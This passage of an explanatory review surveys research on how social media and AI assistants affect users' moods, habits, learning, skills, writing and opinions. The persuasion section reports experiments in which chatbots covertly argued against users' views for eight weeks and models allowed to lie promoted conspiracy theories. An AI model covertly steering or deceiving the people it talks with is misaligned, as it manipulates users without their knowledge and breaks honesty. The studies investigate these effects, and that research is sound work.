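The effects on mood were small too. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) estimates that deactivating Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram by 0.041. Either improvement would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people, ranked by mood, up about two places. A further experiment in the project removed only political advertisements, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and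 Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

Habits changed more than opinions. After the payments for leaving Facebook ended, people who had been away for six weeks spent 23 per cent less time on it than the other participants. Perhaps they had liked the break, or perhaps they had stopped reaching for the app when they were bored. In either case, some of their earlier use seems to have been habit. The participants were volunteers, however. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people to find fewer than 20,000 participants, who did not include anyone unwilling to give up their account for $150.

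### When everyone's software changes

Like other trials of individuals, these experiments miss any effect that would appear only if everyone's software changed.

Suppose a politician's angry posts reach 10,000 people and her calm ones reach 6,000, so she writes angry ones. A researcher then gives 1 per cent of users a feed that halves the reach of angry posts. Her angry posts lose 50 readers and still reach 9,950, so she keeps writing them. If every user had the new feed, her angry posts would reach only 5,000 people, and she would have a reason to write calm ones instead. The experiment can measure how readers respond to seeing fewer angry posts, but it cannot measure how writers would change their posts if everyone had the new feed.

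*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* argues that the Meta feed experiments could miss effects that reach all users. If an engagement-based algorithm leads politicians and newspapers to write more divisively, people with chronological feeds see the result too. Comparing them with people who have algorithmic feeds would then show little difference, even if the algorithm had made both groups angrier. The paper's own experiment found that people felt worse about the other political side after reading tweets chosen by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed.

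Friends can also blur the comparison, because a person with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose algorithmic feeds had influenced what they shared. This kind of influence can be larger than the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed people messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 congressional elections. About 60,000 more people voted because they saw a message, and another 280,000 voted because a friend had seen one. The researchers found the second effect only because they also compared friends of people who had received a message with friends of people who hadn't.

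Experiments that assigned whole colleges or towns would capture more of these effects, as Facebook's early spread across colleges did by accident. They still couldn't show how national newspapers or parties would react, because those address the whole country.

### Social media as a collective trap

Quitting a platform alone also differs from quitting when everyone else does. A student who deletes Instagram while her friends keep it may miss invitations and jokes. If they all deleted it, the invitations would reach her some other way. An experiment that pays a few students to quit measures the effect of quitting alone, so it may make the app look more valuable than it is.

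In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. On average, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students kept theirs. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

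The two TikTok figures are easier to compare if a world without TikTok is valued at $0. Using it along with everyone else is then worth −$28, and being the only one without it is worth $59 less, or −$87. A student may therefore sensibly keep using an app she wishes did not exist, because while the others stay, she can choose only between −$28 and −$87.

By this measure, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. Students without an account would have paid even more than users for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. This is direct evidence for a claim about society, since the apps affected people who did not use them. Economists who look only at what users would charge to leave while others stayed would count the apps as a large benefit. In the published version, Bursztyn and colleagues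 (2025) still conclude that welfare is positive by the standard measure and negative once effects on non-users are included.

The study gives Thoreau's remark a meaning that can be measured. People can be said to serve a tool if they would pay to be rid of it but keep using it because leaving on their own would be worse. Debt and upkeep kept Thoreau's farmer on the farm, whereas these students stay because other students do. Their situation is more like that of the farmers he said were not independent enough to refuse the goods the railway brought.

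The prices are less certain than they look, because few students have ever lived on a campus without these apps. They had to guess what it would be like, and some may have imagined a more sociable month than they would have had. Four weeks is also too short for clubs and friends to settle on other ways of keeping in touch. And the answers come from students, who live close together and care a good deal about what their classmates are doing. The same trap may not exist for other users, such as a retired man who uses Facebook to follow his grandchildren.

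Students could be caught in the trap even if TikTok did not change what they want. They may have wanted company and feared exclusion just as much before they had phones. A better feed would not necessarily free them, since a more enjoyable app is also harder to stop using. They lack a way to leave together, which a group of friends could arrange themselves and which age restrictions are meant to impose on a whole generation.

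## Experiments and records from the use of AI assistants

A page of plain-English instructions can make a chatbot give hints instead of answers without changing the underlying language model. Researchers can therefore compare two designs of an AI assistant much more easily than two designs of a social media feed. Such comparisons help test Kay's belief that designers are responsible for what a tool does to its users.

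### One model in two designs

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with textbooks and notes only, with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version.

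An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions for both chatbots. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot had to help with the problem and do as the pupil asked, so a pupil who typed "What is the answer?" usually got an answer. The tutoring chatbot could not give the full solution. It had to ask what the pupil had tried and offer the smallest useful hint, perhaps a question about the slopes of parallel lines. Teachers also gave it the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a list of common mistakes.

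The main comparison covered 839 pupils. These are their estimated average scores out of 100:

| How pupils practised | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 5.4 marks (17 per cent) lower in the exam than those who had never had AI. This gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil down eight places in a class of 100. The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores.

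The pupils misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor believed it had improved their exam results.

The tutor chatbot gave answers less readily than the plain version, and it was also the only one that had the correct solutions. When the researchers asked the plain version for answers, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. If its errors had taught pupils bad mathematics, the pupils should have done worst in the exam on the kinds of problem whose logic the chatbot had got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of that, and concluded that pupils had mostly copied answers without working through them. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove any bad teaching but also give pupils less reason to check what they copy.

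This is the best evidence so far for Kay's contrast between the bicycle and the car, since both groups had the same model and only one learned less. It also shows that a trial can reveal some harms within a school term, before a product reaches everyone. But the exam came straight after the practice and covered the same topic. Pupils failed to learn something they might have learned that day, which is different from losing an ability they already had or reasoning worse about other things.

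The tutor's result is also a little disappointing, because it prevented the harm without improving anyone's unaided work. Other tutors have done better. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in mathematics exercises that required students to get three answers right in a row. The most encouraging gains on a later test came from combining the AI with this rule, but they were marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised.

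### When students choose how to use it

Most students use AI assistants that nobody has set up to protect their learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested the effect of such assistants at Middlebury College in Vermont. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a week later they still had an advantage, though a smaller one.

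The two studies set different tasks, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the Turkish one. A pupil practising algebra learns by solving the problems, so a chatbot that solves them takes away the practice. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and ideas about a topic, and those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. A test of their unaided essay writing might have given a different result.

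The gains lasted a week among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The researchers did not assign these two approaches, so the students who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic from the start. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, surveys of American science and engineering students found that 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers.

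Records from ordinary schoolwork cover many more students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used logs from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. One of the others, Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. That is possible, but the ALEKS logs don't cover either subject. They also don't record whether a student opens a chatbot on her phone, so researchers have to infer AI use from the pattern of answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general difficulty that trials measure learning in small groups, while usage records cover huge numbers of people without measuring what they learn.

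### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who already have a skill still need to add to it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 experienced users of the programming language Python as they learned Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

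The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. Calculated from the paper's own figures, the gap is slightly smaller, at 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large for half an hour's work. The groups differed most in finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. They took about two minutes longer on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though four of them ran out of time on the second task.

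Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
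| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. This does not show that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose their own approach, and the more able or curious programmers may have chosen to ask. If so, they should be compared with the more able half of the other group, who presumably also scored above their group's average. A proper test would have to assign people to ask for explanations.

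The conditions probably also encouraged delegation, because participants received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could. Those conditions resemble some jobs more than a good apprenticeship. The quiz immediately followed the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group would remember after using Trio for a month.

The researchers also had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first trial run, 35 per cent of those assigned to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still used it after a sterner warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

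### Doctors looking for polyps

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether experienced doctors lose skill after using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres, before and after the doctors had begun to use it regularly. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The margin of error for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

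A decline over time can have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have changed in ways that statistical adjustment didn't capture.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues planned a similar comparison in advance for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. This table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

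| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse in the last stage than in the first. But the Norwegian study does not fully contradict the Polish one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Three of the six experienced doctors did only about 100 examinations with the software, which may be too few for a habit to weaken, though the other three did between 213 and 312. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend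 on it.

Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The Polish result justifies regular tests of doctors' unaided performance, though it does not establish that AI caused them to lose skill.

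### Essays, brain recordings and surveys

The most widely reported study of AI and thinking came from the MIT Media Lab in June 2025. In "Your Brain on ChatGPT", Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity as they wrote. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups.

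The quotation result is easy to believe, since people remember what they compose better than what they paste. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Reading and copying from a screen is a different task from composing sentences, so the recordings should differ whether or not ChatGPT does any harm.

A fourth session, for which only 18 people returned, tested whether any effect remained after the tool was gone. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and showed weaker connections than people who had written unaided throughout. Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt". Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, who study learning at the University of South Australia, replied that the unaided writers had had three sessions to get used to the task, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. Milan Stankovic and colleagues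 later published a formal comment criticising the sample size, the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. Kosmyna asked journalists not to write that ChatGPT damages the brain. Only nine people switched in each direction, so the last session is better treated as a reason for a larger experiment than as evidence of lasting change.

Surveys cover many people but measure thinking only indirectly. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work to describe 936 tasks they had done with it. People who trusted the AI more to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

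The survey can show where workers believe they are making less effort, but not that they have become worse at thinking, since nobody tested them. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture the effects of using AI at all. A worker who trusts an assistant to tidy up a routine email may be right not to think hard about it. The Turkish pupils could not tell whether AI had helped them learn, which is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of what it has done to their minds.

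### Writing with a biased assistant

Someone who accepts a sentence from an assistant may also come to accept the opinion in it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text either for or against social media. The suggestions affected both the opinions in people's posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

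In 2024 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reported similar shifts on other public issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias didn't reduce the effect.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. Suggestions appear just as a writer is deciding what to say, so they draw her attention to some ideas and away from others. She then rewords the suggestion and adds her own experience, which makes the idea feel like hers. The researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't strictly establish cause. Their account is plausible, though, and the effect it describes comes from the tool's design, since the same paragraph in a newspaper would not interrupt her while she was working out her own view.

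These surveys came shortly after the writing. Some people may have wanted to appear consistent with what they had just written, and opinions could have drifted back within days.

### Open and covert persuasion

An AI has more opportunity to persuade in a conversation than through a suggested sentence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had prepared and stood to win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

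The advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information very quickly. When the researchers made an AI write at human speed and length, coached experts could match it. The effects can also last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate change in opinion remained a month after a conversation.

People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought a chatbot's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing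 with it.

Studies of television could not separate the effects of the medium from those of the programmes. Tomaino's experiments come close, because the source of the arguments stayed the same and only people's beliefs about that source varied. The effect may well fade as people get used to chatbots that concede when a user objects.

An assistant's effect on its users' beliefs also depends on what its designers allow it to say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to try.

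In all these experiments, people had a conversation designed to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

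Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers concluded that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through a debate. A few days earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies does not carry over to the real world.

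Covert argument probably had a small effect largely because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot while asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. The result doesn't show that assistants have little influence on subjects people raise often, such as their health or a quarrel with a partner. The experiment also pushed people against whatever view they already held. A popular chatbot with a slant would push all its users the same way, and one point can decide a close referendum. But many other small influences on voters can also decide one, and covert argument about policy seems to be a very inefficient way to influence them.

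None of this settles whether AI changes people's values. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a tax raises less money than she thought may turn against it without any change in her values. The donations to Save the Children are closer to evidence about values because they cost people money, but the donors may have already cared about children and only needed a persuasive request.

### American suggestions and the word "delve"

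Writing assistants can also make people from different cultures write more alike. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues at Cornell University asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some received automatic suggestions as they typed. The suggestions tended to suit American writers. An Indian who typed "S" to start the name of the film star Shah Rukh Khan might see Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson instead.

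The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indians' writing towards American style. The Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions, compared with 19 per cent for the Americans, but changed them more often and so saved less time. These effects appeared in essays written with the tool, and the study doesn't show that anyone went on writing in an American style without it or thought differently about their festivals. Still, if millions of Indians write this way every day, their readers will see less Indian English, whether or not they use an assistant themselves.

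Some of the vocabulary has spread to speech. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed about 280,000 videos of talks on academic YouTube channels and found that words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with ChatGPT. Bryce Anderson and colleagues reduced that problem in 2025 by using 22 million words of unscripted conversation from podcasts about science and technology. They also found a rise in words associated with AI, but no general rise in their synonyms.

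Neither team knew which speakers used chatbots, so people may have picked up the words from colleagues, or the words may already have been coming into fashion. If chatbots did cause the change, it is real but very shallow, since a person who says "delve into" instead of "look into" has not acquired a new thought. It would still suggest that habits from a tool can carry over into speech when the tool is not in use, and that more important habits are worth looking for.

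### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

Theoretical computer scientists have changed some of their rules because of AI. Their work consists largely of proofs, and a good proof used to be fair evidence that its author understood it. In "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies", the committee for the Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the field's leading conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences attracted about 800 submissions each, and the public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665 in November 2026.

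The committee allowed both authors and reviewers to use AI, but it limited each author to five papers, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. These rules apply equally to everyone who submits, so AI has changed the institution even for mathematicians who don't use it.

The committee's statement is testimony from people who know the field well, but it doesn't measure how many authors fail to understand their papers or show that mathematicians reason less well than they did. Someone who understands a hundred proofs and submits one more that she doesn't understand has lost no ability, but readers can no longer tell from the paper whether its author understands the proof. The video may help them, at least until authors begin to rehearse explanations written by an AI. The committee describes the rules as an experiment, and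 the conference has not yet taken place.
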